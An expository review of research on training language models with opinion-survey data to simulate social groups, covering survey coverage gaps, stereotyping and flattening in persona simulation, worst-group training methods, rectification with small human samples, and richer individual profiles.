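Researchers who fine-tune models on surveys treat the recorded answers as the truth about a group. If the survey left out part of the group or asked about the wrong things, a model can match the data perfectly and still misrepresent the group. Neither the distance measures nor the corrections for sampling noise would reveal this, because researchers calculate both from the same respondents.

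### Who is missing from the sample

Most of SubPOP comes from Pew's American Trends Panel, one of the more carefully run opinion surveys. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a wave from August 2026 with 5,166 respondents. Pew recruits the panel by post, from an address list that covers an estimated 90–98% of the population, and interviews people only in English and Spanish. Pew does not try to represent people in institutions such as prisons and nursing homes, and people who sleep rough are unlikely to receive Pew's invitation. About 12% of those invited respond to the recruitment survey, 74% of those agree to join the panel, 40% of those who agreed were still active in August, and 92% of the panel members sampled completed the survey. Multiplying these rates gives a cumulative response rate of 3%.

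Coverage is often worse in developing countries. *Missing Millions and Measuring Development Progress* (Carr-Hill) estimates that the sampling lists for household surveys omit 250 million people worldwide. These surveys exclude homeless people, nomads and people in institutions by design, and in practice they also reach too few people in slums, insecure areas and unstable households. Together these groups make up a large fraction of the world's poorest people. In Europe, 1.3% of people lived in communal housing, such as nursing homes, student halls, prisons and refugee centres, in 2011, according to *Hard to Survey and Negligible* (Schanze, 2023). Leaving them out hardly changes a national average, but it could badly distort results for refugees or the frail elderly.

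The language of a survey can also exclude people. Pew Research Center's *Polling methods are changing* (2020) cites a 2012 survey of 3,511 Asian Americans in which 60% of people interviewed in English supported legal abortion in most or all cases, compared with 35% of those interviewed in an Asian language. About 32% of Asian American adults do not speak English very well. If all of them needed an interview in an Asian language, the group's true level of support would be about 52%, and an English-only poll would overstate it by 8 points. A model that reproduced that poll exactly would overstate support by the same amount, but its error measured against the poll would be zero.

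Small groups can also be missing from survey results because samples include too few of their members. A representative sample of 1,000 American adults would include only 59 Asian Americans, with a margin of error of at least 13 points. Pollsters commonly do not publish results for subgroups of fewer than 100 people, according to Good Morning America's *Why Asian Americans often appear underrepresented in polling and research*. Groups defined by more than one trait are even smaller. A representative sample of 5,000 would include about 295 Asian Americans, and if a tenth of them shared another trait, that subgroup would have only about 30 people.

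Some identities never enter the data because nobody asks about them. The Williams Institute's *Removal of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity from Federal Data Collections* (2026) reports that US agencies removed at least one question on these topics from about 360 federal surveys, forms and other data collections in a single year. Gender identity was dropped from 338 of them and sexual orientation from at least 60. NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) reports a plan to stop asking about race in the 2030 census and to exclude non-citizens without a green card from a key set of results. Pew takes its racial benchmarks from a different Census Bureau survey, but pollsters can correct a sample only for traits on which reliable population figures exist.

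Pollsters can partly correct for under-representation. Pew pays people in hard-to-reach groups more to take part, recruits extra members of small groups, and weights the answers to match the population on traits such as race, education, religion and past vote. It has also surveyed about 7,000 Asian adults in English and five other languages. But weighting cannot recover the views of people who never took part. It gives more weight to the answers of similar people who did, which works only if both groups hold similar opinions. On abortion, for example, the views of English-speaking Asian Americans are a poor guide to the views of those who speak only an Asian language.

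### Who writes the questions

Pew writes its own questionnaires in consultation with SSRS, the company that conducts the interviews. Respondents choose among the answers offered, so a group's main concern may never enter the data. For example, a pollster might ask disabled people whether the government should spend more, less or the same on benefits. Someone whose real complaint is that the assessments are humiliating has to pick one of the three or refuse to answer. Training on the replies shifts a model's probability among those three options, and collecting more replies to the same question doesn't add a fourth option.

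Researchers also choose the names of the groups. Connecticut Public's *5 things to know about a major new Pew poll of Asians* (2023) reports that only 16% of respondents in Pew's large survey of Asians in the United States called themselves "Asian American", and most preferred a specific ethnicity. A persona prompt that begins "You are Asian American" therefore uses a label that most of these people would not choose themselves.

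The problem grows when researchers apply their categories in other countries. Yogarajan, Dobbie and colleagues argue in *Tackling Bias in Pre-trained Language Models* (2023) that developers can't "plug in" existing methods for detecting and reducing bias to meet the needs of Māori and other under-represented peoples. Most of those methods deal with bias between men and women, or between social groups in rich countries such as the United States. New Zealanders also mix Māori words into everyday English, which a test written elsewhere is unlikely to cover.

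The best argument for standard questions is that they let researchers compare groups. To tell whether a model predicts Māori people's answers less accurately than other New Zealanders', researchers need both groups to have answered the same questions. Open-ended interviews give people more room to raise their own concerns, but they are harder to compare. The training stage that included AlignSurvey's interviews barely improved results on a Chinese questionnaire, though a questionnaire with fixed answers is a poor test of what else the model learned from the interviews.

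### When a label replaces a person

Essentialism is the belief that members of a social category are alike because they share an underlying nature. A model can behave as if this were true even if the researcher who built it doesn't believe it. In *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) divided 2,000 World Values Survey respondents into three groups by socioeconomic status and had Llama-3.1-8B answer from each person's profile. They measured the separation between groups with a silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and near 1 when each is compact and far from the others. The score was −0.02 for the real people and 0.19 for the simulated ones, so the model had made people within each group more alike and the groups more different.

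This can happen even if a model's probabilities are correct. Suppose 60% of poor people and 40% of rich people agree with a statement. With greedy decoding, a model that learned both figures would answer "agree" for every poor person and "disagree" for every rich one, turning a difference of 20 points into one of 100. Wang, Zhou and colleagues used greedy decoding in their main experiments, so it may explain part of the separation.

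Their remedy is to give the model more information about each person than a profile contains. They followed 100 people through fifteen waves of the UK Household Longitudinal Study and trained a small, separate set of added weights for each person on the life events they had reported. They also put the most relevant events in the prompt. They then compared the variation among a group's simulated members with the variation among its real members. Across three models, the mismatch was 0.35–0.38 with a profile alone and 0.23–0.29 with the new method. Prompts containing random life events reduced it to 0.30–0.34, so more than a third of the improvement may not depend on information about the particular person.

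The method also makes the coverage problem worse, because the researchers kept only people who had taken part in every wave of the survey. This probably excluded many of those with the least settled lives.

A demographic label can still be useful even though it doesn't determine anyone's view. Orlikowski and colleagues found that four traits barely helped a model predict how new people would rate a text, but they cite earlier evidence that background matters most when the text concerns the rater's own group, as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic comments. Without any labels, a model cannot distinguish groups and will predict answers for the minority that are close to the majority's. It is safer to train on the full range of answers under each label and sample from the result.

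### Survey questions as a test of a model

A model that matches every group's answers on every question may still not simulate any realistic individuals. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) asked four small models 143 World Values Survey questions in English, German and Czech. The models were not fine-tuned on survey data or given personas. Libovický treated each sampled conversation as one respondent and compared the results with real answers from six countries.

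Some of the models did well when judged one question at a time. When Mistral reasoned before answering and Libovický sampled its replies, the average squared difference from American answers was 0.022, within the range of 0.009 to 0.024 between pairs of Western countries. But the result depended heavily on the method. With greedy decoding, the same model and prompt gave a difference of 0.188, far larger than the 0.069 between Germany and Iran, the most dissimilar pair of countries.

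Libovický then examined which answers go together. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. The study calculated the correlation between answers to every pair of questions, both across people and across a model's conversations, and measured the distance between the two sets of correlations. Human populations were 0.64 to 0.95 apart, even for countries as different as the United States and Iran, while the models were 1.1 to 2.1 away from people.

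Mistral's most accurate setup had a distance of 1.62, and its answers were much too consistent with one another. The overall strength of its correlations was 2.80, compared with about 1.66 for people. Llama 3's correlations were about as strong overall as people's, at 1.70, but its distance was still 1.29 because the opinions that went together in its answers were not the ones that go together in people's.

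*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using the respondent coverage gap, a measure that compares the full sets of answers given by simulated and real respondents. On both surveys it used, no model covered real respondents as well as a human sample did. In the main tests, every model did worse than a crude baseline that draws each answer independently, ignoring any connection between one person's opinions. Adjusting the models' answers to match how often real respondents gave each answer let them beat this baseline, but not a statistical model that also reproduces correlations between answers.

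Fine-tuning on survey data might improve how a model represents marginalised groups, but training on the percentage of a group that gives each answer, one question at a time, provides no direct information about how people's answers combine. If half of a group support gay marriage and half attend church weekly, the share who do both could be anything from none to half. A model can therefore easily miss gay churchgoers and other people with unusual combinations of views or traits, even when it gets every percentage right.

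Libovický also argues that survey researchers can assume people's answers are somewhat related to their behaviour, but nobody can assume this of a model. Good survey scores are therefore weak evidence about what an assistant will write for a user.

### Exchanging one dominant voice for another

Training a model on survey data can correct an outsider's view of a group but leave only the view of the group's majority. Suppose 55% of a religious minority answer yes to a question and 45% answer no. A model without survey training gives yes a probability of only 30%, because outsiders wrote most of its training text. Researchers then train it on the group's most common answer until it always answers yes.

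| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of yes (real share: 55%) | 30% | 100% |
| Matches the group's most common answer | No | Yes |
| Members whose answer it predicts, with greedy decoding | 45% | 55% |
| Wasserstein distance from the real shares | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Both accuracy scores improve, but the model's answers are further from the group's than before. The outsiders' picture of the group at least included people on both sides. Training on the share of the group that gave each answer would bring the distance to zero.

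The 45% may also share a characteristic, such as gender. If the group is half men and half women, and 75% of the men but only 35% of the women say yes, the overall share is 55%. The model will then give the men's answer as the view of the whole faith, although most women disagree.

The effect compounds over several questions. If five questions each split 55 to 45 and the answers are unrelated, only about 5% of members hold the majority view on all five. Real answers are usually related, so the true figure would tend to be higher, but the "typical member" that the model portrays could still be rare. The majority answer in a survey can also be due to chance. In a random sample of 30 people from this group, "no" would be the more common answer almost a quarter of the time.

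A broad label can have the same effect even when researchers train on full shares. Pew's article on Asian Americans points out that results for the whole group mostly reflect people of Chinese, Indian and Filipino origin, who greatly outnumber Pakistani and Laotian Americans. The larger groups also tend to be richer and better educated. Giving "Asian" and "white" equal weight in training does not correct the imbalance within "Asian".

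Some researchers prefer to train models on what members of a group write rather than on their survey answers. Atsizelti, Hürriyetoğlu and colleagues (2025), in *De-Biasing Large Language Models*, plan to fine-tune several open models on Turkish tweets that annotators have sorted by ideology. They hope to stop models from portraying a group's members as all making the same decisions and from erasing minorities within the group. In their earlier work, putting such texts in the prompt produced only limited results. The source for the project is a conference abstract, which describes three planned tests but reports no findings.

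Text written by group members isn't limited to a pollster's fixed options, but it gives more influence to those who write most. People who tweet about their ideology are unlikely to be typical of everyone who holds it. When Hu and colleagues trained small models on partisan American posts, the models' output became much more hostile to outsiders.

In a survey, a quiet person's answers can count as much as an activist's. This is the best argument for survey data, along with the weakness of the usual alternatives. Davies and colleagues note that only 19% of biographies on Wikipedia, a common source of training text, are about women. They also object to developers treating paid raters as a source of "human values", since values differ between individuals and cultures. The pools of raters can also be tiny. The five datasets that Orlikowski and colleagues combined had between 104 and 1,481 raters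 each. A random sample of several thousand people, whose gaps are known, is a better guide to what a group thinks. For many groups, a developer who rejects imperfect surveys is left with whatever the model learned from the web.

This argument does not apply to every survey. Pew warns that most online panels recruit cheaply from whichever internet users are willing to join, and there is much less reason to think these panels represent anybody.

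### Data that communities help to produce

Communities can also decide what to measure. For *WinoQueer* (2023), Felkner and colleagues surveyed LGBTQ+ people about the stereotypes and prejudice they face, then turned the answers into a test for language models. Most of the models they tested showed considerable bias. Fine-tuning on text by or about the community reduced this bias somewhat, and social media posts by members worked better than news articles by outsiders. This supports the idea behind the Turkish project, at least when the aim is to reduce prejudice rather than simulate opinion. *WinoQueer-NL* (2026) adapts the test to Dutch language and culture.

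In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), civil-society organisations and community members helped from the start to decide what to ask health chatbots, how to build the test and how to score the replies. This let them judge whether the advice was understandable and practical for people with their resources, which checking replies against a fixed set of correct answers would not show. *MonitrLLM* (2026) offers a browser extension and other software that a community can use to evaluate models on its own tasks, by its own definition of success.

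These projects mainly test models, and none trained a model on answers to survey questions that a community had written. They also let researchers make most decisions about how the data is used later. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) argues that communities should decide what cultural knowledge researchers record, how they interpret it and who may use it. It cites community data trusts and local language archives as working examples.

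Community control does not guarantee that the people who take part represent the community. Those who join a data trust or answer a call for volunteers may be better educated, better connected or more politically active than other members, and a civil-society organisation may have its own priorities. Felkner and colleagues' method is good at finding harms that outsiders overlook, but estimating how common an opinion is among LGBTQ+ people still requires a representative sample. A community could write the questions and have a pollster do the sampling, if the pollster can find enough of its members.

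## Tests of ways to close the gaps

Better surveys would help small groups, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers have also tried to reduce disparities with the data they have. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the average loss, so overall scores can improve while performance for one group lags, and balanced sampling has not reliably prevented this. Some researchers change the training to prioritise the group for which the model performs worst. Others correct a model's estimates afterwards with a small human sample, or give the model far more information about each person than a demographic profile contains.

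### Training for the worst-served group

Worst-group training replaces the average loss with the loss for whichever group the model currently predicts worst. If L_g(π) is the loss of a model π on group g, the aim is to find the model that achieves

min over π of ( max over g of L_g(π) )

Researchers approach this minimum in repeated steps:

1. Compute the loss for each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × its loss), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
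3. Take one training step on the weighted sum of the losses, then start again.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.4 and 0.9. With a step size of η = 1, which is much larger than those used in practice, the new weights are in the ratio 0.5e^0.4 to 0.5e^0.9. This gives 0.38 and 0.62, so the second group has more influence on the next training step. If that step changes the losses to 0.45 and 0.7, the weights become 0.32 and 0.68. The weights stop changing only when the two losses are equal.

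Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, built this procedure into DPO and into IPO, a related method that is less prone to push a model towards certainty. MaxMin-RLHF, also from 2024, trains a separate reward model for each group and, at each step, improves the language model for whichever group is worst off.

Ramesh and colleagues tested their version of IPO on Gemma-2B with survey data from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Compared with ordinary IPO, it lowered the loss for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. The two countries whose weight increased during training appear to be Egypt and Japan, which had more data than India or China, so a shortage of examples was probably not their problem. However, the preferred answer in every training pair was a country's most common one, so the test shows only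 that the model became more even across countries at predicting the most common answers.

A high loss also doesn't always mean that a model predicts a group's answers poorly. Suppose one group splits evenly on a yes/no question and another splits 90 to 10. A model that predicts both splits perfectly has a cross-entropy loss of 0.69 for the first group and 0.33 for the second, so worst-group training would keep raising the first group's weight even though the model has nothing left to learn. Using KL divergence avoids this, but sampling noise can still make a small group's loss look too high. Differences in how much each group's members disagree could also explain why *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* found unequal gains across groups from equal training budgets.

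*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) gives the most detailed recent figures. It used reinforcement learning to train small models to give a probability for each survey option, and scored each prediction by its similarity to each group's answers. It combined the groups' scores in three ways: a plain average, the lowest score only, and adaptive weights that favour groups with low past scores. Each table cell gives the average score across groups, then the worst group's score. A perfect score is 1.

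| Data and model | Before training | Plain average | Lowest score only | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma-2-2B | 0.682 / 0.672 | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| Countries, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.664 / 0.659 | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| Countries, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.730 / 0.723 | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| US groups, Gemma-2-2B | 0.763 / 0.658 | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.872 / 0.842 |
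| US groups, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.681 / 0.561 | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.872 / 0.841 |

In three of these five cases, training on the lowest score alone gave the worst group a slightly worse score than training on a plain average. Adaptive weights gave the worst group its best score in all five. They did so without lowering the average, except for Qwen on the US groups, where training on the lowest score alone produced a better average (0.823 against 0.780).

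Adaptive weights beat a plain average on the average score, which is odd because training with a plain average maximises that score. The adaptive runs may have learned faster. For the US groups, most of the improvement came from the training itself, not the adaptive weights. With Gemma, the worst group's shortfall from the average fell from 0.105 to 0.037 with a plain average and to 0.030 with adaptive weights. Between countries, the shortfall was tiny before training and grew slightly.

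Srewa and colleagues' headline improvement of up to 28% for the worst-scoring group comes from a separate test in which the models ranked the options. Gemma's worst-group score was 0.359 after training with a plain average and 0.461 after training with adaptive weights. But it was 0.434 before any training, so much of the 28% gain only recovers what training with the plain average had lost.

These models also give one answer for everybody, because they are prompted for what "a typical group" would choose. Where groups disagree, the most even-handed answer is a compromise that fits none of them. The target answers in both training and testing were another model's predictions of each group's opinions, so for a group with little data, a high score may show only that the two models give similar answers.

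Worst-group weighting may be riskier for the small models that survey researchers usually train. On a labelling task without survey data, *STaR-DRO* (2026) found that the standard method improved a 70-billion-parameter model but lowered the scores of three smaller ones by an average of 1.9 points on the paper's main measure. It attributes the lower scores partly to noise in the group losses, which small models handle badly.

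Researchers can also apply weights earlier, when they decide whose opinions to collect. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proves that a plan that maximises average benefit can leave a subgroup's needs unmet, even when the budget could cover everyone's. It also proves that suitable weights can prevent this.

### Correcting estimates with a small human sample

Rectification corrects a figure calculated from a model's answers without changing the model. Suppose a model simulates 10,000 people, and 70% of them support a policy. The researcher also surveys 100 real people and has the model predict their answers. It predicts that 68 of them support the policy, but only 50 do. The model overestimates support by 18 points in this sample, so the corrected estimate for the population is 52%. Running the simulation again would still give 70%, and the individual simulated people would be no more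 realistic.

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, use a version that can rely on the model to a greater or lesser degree:

estimate = λ × (average prediction for the population) + average of (real answer − λ × prediction) in the human sample

Setting λ to 1 gives the calculation above, and setting it to 0 gives the plain average of the human answers. The researchers choose the λ that gives the most precise estimate.

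They tested it on three questions, about daily calorie intake, living standards compared with one's parents', and the political neutrality of the US Supreme Court. The four simulation methods alone had average errors of 35–86%. The paper's abstract gives this range as 24–86%, but the 24% belongs to a baseline without a language model. The largest single error was 181%, on the calorie question, from models fine-tuned on SubPOP's opinion data. This is equivalent to an estimate of nearly 5,000 calories a day when the true average was 1,766.

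Rectification with 100 human answers reduced the average errors to 2.8–5.4%. Most of this improvement came from the human answers, which would have given an unbiased estimate without the simulation. The best λ averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, so the corrected estimates depended mainly on those answers. Adding the simulation made 100 human answers as informative as 101 to 107 human answers alone, on average, and 114 at best.

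Krsteski and colleagues also checked the effect on subgroups, using a fine-tuned model's estimates of calorie intake:

| Subgroup | Error before (%) | Error after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 4.6 | 7.3 |
| Men | 13.9 | 8.7 |
| White | 7.9 | 4.4 |
| Black | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| Mexican American | 7.8 | 4.8 |
| Income $35,000–44,999 | 8.3 | 4.3 |
| Income $100,000 and over | 8.3 | 5.5 |

The gap between men and women shrank from 9.2 points to 1.4, but partly because the estimate for women got worse. A small gap opened between the two income groups even though both estimates improved. Such side effects are to be expected because the method applied the same correction to everyone, which helps a group only if the model's error for that group is in the same direction as the model's overall error.

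A random sample of 100 people from this survey would include about 19 Mexican Americans and 10 people in the lower income band, too few to calculate a separate, reliable correction for each group.

Flattening makes the problem worse, because if a model predicts the same answer for every member of a group, the prediction cancels out of the formula and leaves only the average of the group's human answers. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) shows more generally that the benefit of rectification depends on how well predictions track differences between people, which is separate from how accurate the predictions are. In Ziaei's most accurate model, the simulated answers for Nigerians were nearly all the same, so rectification would add almost nothing for them.

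Researchers also have to divide their human answers between fine-tuning and rectification, because a model that has memorised people's answers appears to make no errors on them, leaving nothing to correct. With 1,000 answers, Krsteski and colleagues got the lowest error by using 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for rectification.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Beyond the Mean* when they compared prompting, rectification and fine-tuning on a pilot sample of 74 South Koreans. The sample came from a survey of 1,466 people who had rated the accuracy of true and false claims about COVID-19, and the researchers aimed to predict the other 1,392 people's ratings.

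People rated the false claims 2.04 out of 4 on average. Four prompted simulations gave averages between 1.77 and 2.06, and rectification moved all four to 2.11 or 2.12. This brought the lowest average closer to the human one but moved the other three further away. The corrected averages were almost identical, so they probably reflect little more than the average of the 74 people in the pilot, which must have been slightly too high.

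Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the pilot data gave mixed results. A version with an added layer for choosing among the answer options matched the spread of people's ability to tell true claims from false ones much better than any prompted model did. A version that wrote its answers as text did worse than the best prompted model on every headline measure. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance may account for part of the difference.

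The better model worked better for some groups than others. Choi and colleagues measured how closely it reproduced the relationships between people's traits and their ability to judge claims, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. It scored 0.85 overall, 0.69 for people aged 55 to 69, and 0.40 for conservatives. The conservatives' score is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.65, and the pilot probably included only about 11 of them. The average error for an individual conservative was 0.61, the same as for the whole sample, so checking average error alone would have missed the gap.

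*Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) concludes that simulation is most useful when real data are limited but not extremely scarce. Data on many small minorities are too scarce to meet this condition.

### Learning more about each person

A richer description of a person leaves less for a model to fill in with stereotypes. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. They then put each transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into the prompt of a language model they had not fine-tuned and told it to answer as that person.

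On the General Social Survey, these agents gave the person's own answer 69% of the time. People who retook the survey two weeks later repeated their own answers 81% of the time, so the agents were 85% as accurate as the people themselves. Agents that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology were 71% as accurate.

The interviews also narrowed some gaps. The difference in accuracy on the survey between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups fell from 12.4 percentage points to 7.9. The racial gap fell from 3.3 points to 2.1, and the gender gap, already small, hardly changed.

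The evidence on race is weak because only 53 participants identified as Asian and 154 as Black. The standard deviation of adjusted accuracy across individuals was 11 points, so the average for 53 people has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is larger than the reduction in the racial gap.

Later work suggests that long interviews may be unnecessary. In the original study, agents built from people's answers to other surveys and games were clearly less accurate than agents built from interviews. But in a revised version of the paper, *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals* (2026), agents built from survey answers were 82% accurate, compared with 83% for interview agents. Agents built from both were 86% accurate, compared with 74% for agents given only demographics, and the gaps by race and ideology still narrowed.

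*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) tested a similar idea on attitudes to retirement. Giving each agent about 175 of a real person's survey answers, instead of seven demographic facts, brought the distributions of answers 29% closer to people's on average. The agents still tended to give middling answers and showed more financial knowledge than real respondents. That could hide the needs of people with little financial knowledge, even if the average fit is good.

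In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) turn a World Values Survey respondent's answers to only ten questions about values into sentences beginning "You", then have a model answer other questions as that person. They average the model's answers across many such personas to get an estimate for the country.

Predictions were worse when the sentences only encouraged the original answer than when they also guarded against wider assumptions, such as that someone who opposes homosexuality must be conservative in general. This is some evidence that part of the error in persona prompting comes from stereotyping.

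Across twelve models and ten countries, value personas usually predicted a country's average answers better than a country label or demographic profile did. The error fell most in countries whose answers the models had predicted badly, such as Ghana, which narrowed the gap with countries such as the United Kingdom. Some of the gain may come from overlap between questions, since a person's view of homosexuality is a good predictor of their view of divorce, which was one of the test questions.

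The personas' answers still varied too little, so Abels and colleagues added a calibration step. It raises the temperature, which spreads out the model's probabilities but also shifts the average answer, and then tilts the probabilities to restore the original average. For example, if a model gives the answers 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 70%, 28% and 2%, the average is 1.32. A temperature of 2 changes the probabilities to about 56%, 35% and 9% and the average to 1.54. Tilting them back to an average of 1.32 gives 71.6%, 24.8% and 3.6%, which is slightly more varied than the original.

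This brought the variety of the simulated answers much closer to people's without changing the predicted averages. But it adds disagreement without showing which people disagree, as mixing in another model's answers does. The country samples were large enough for national averages, but the study did not test minorities within a country.
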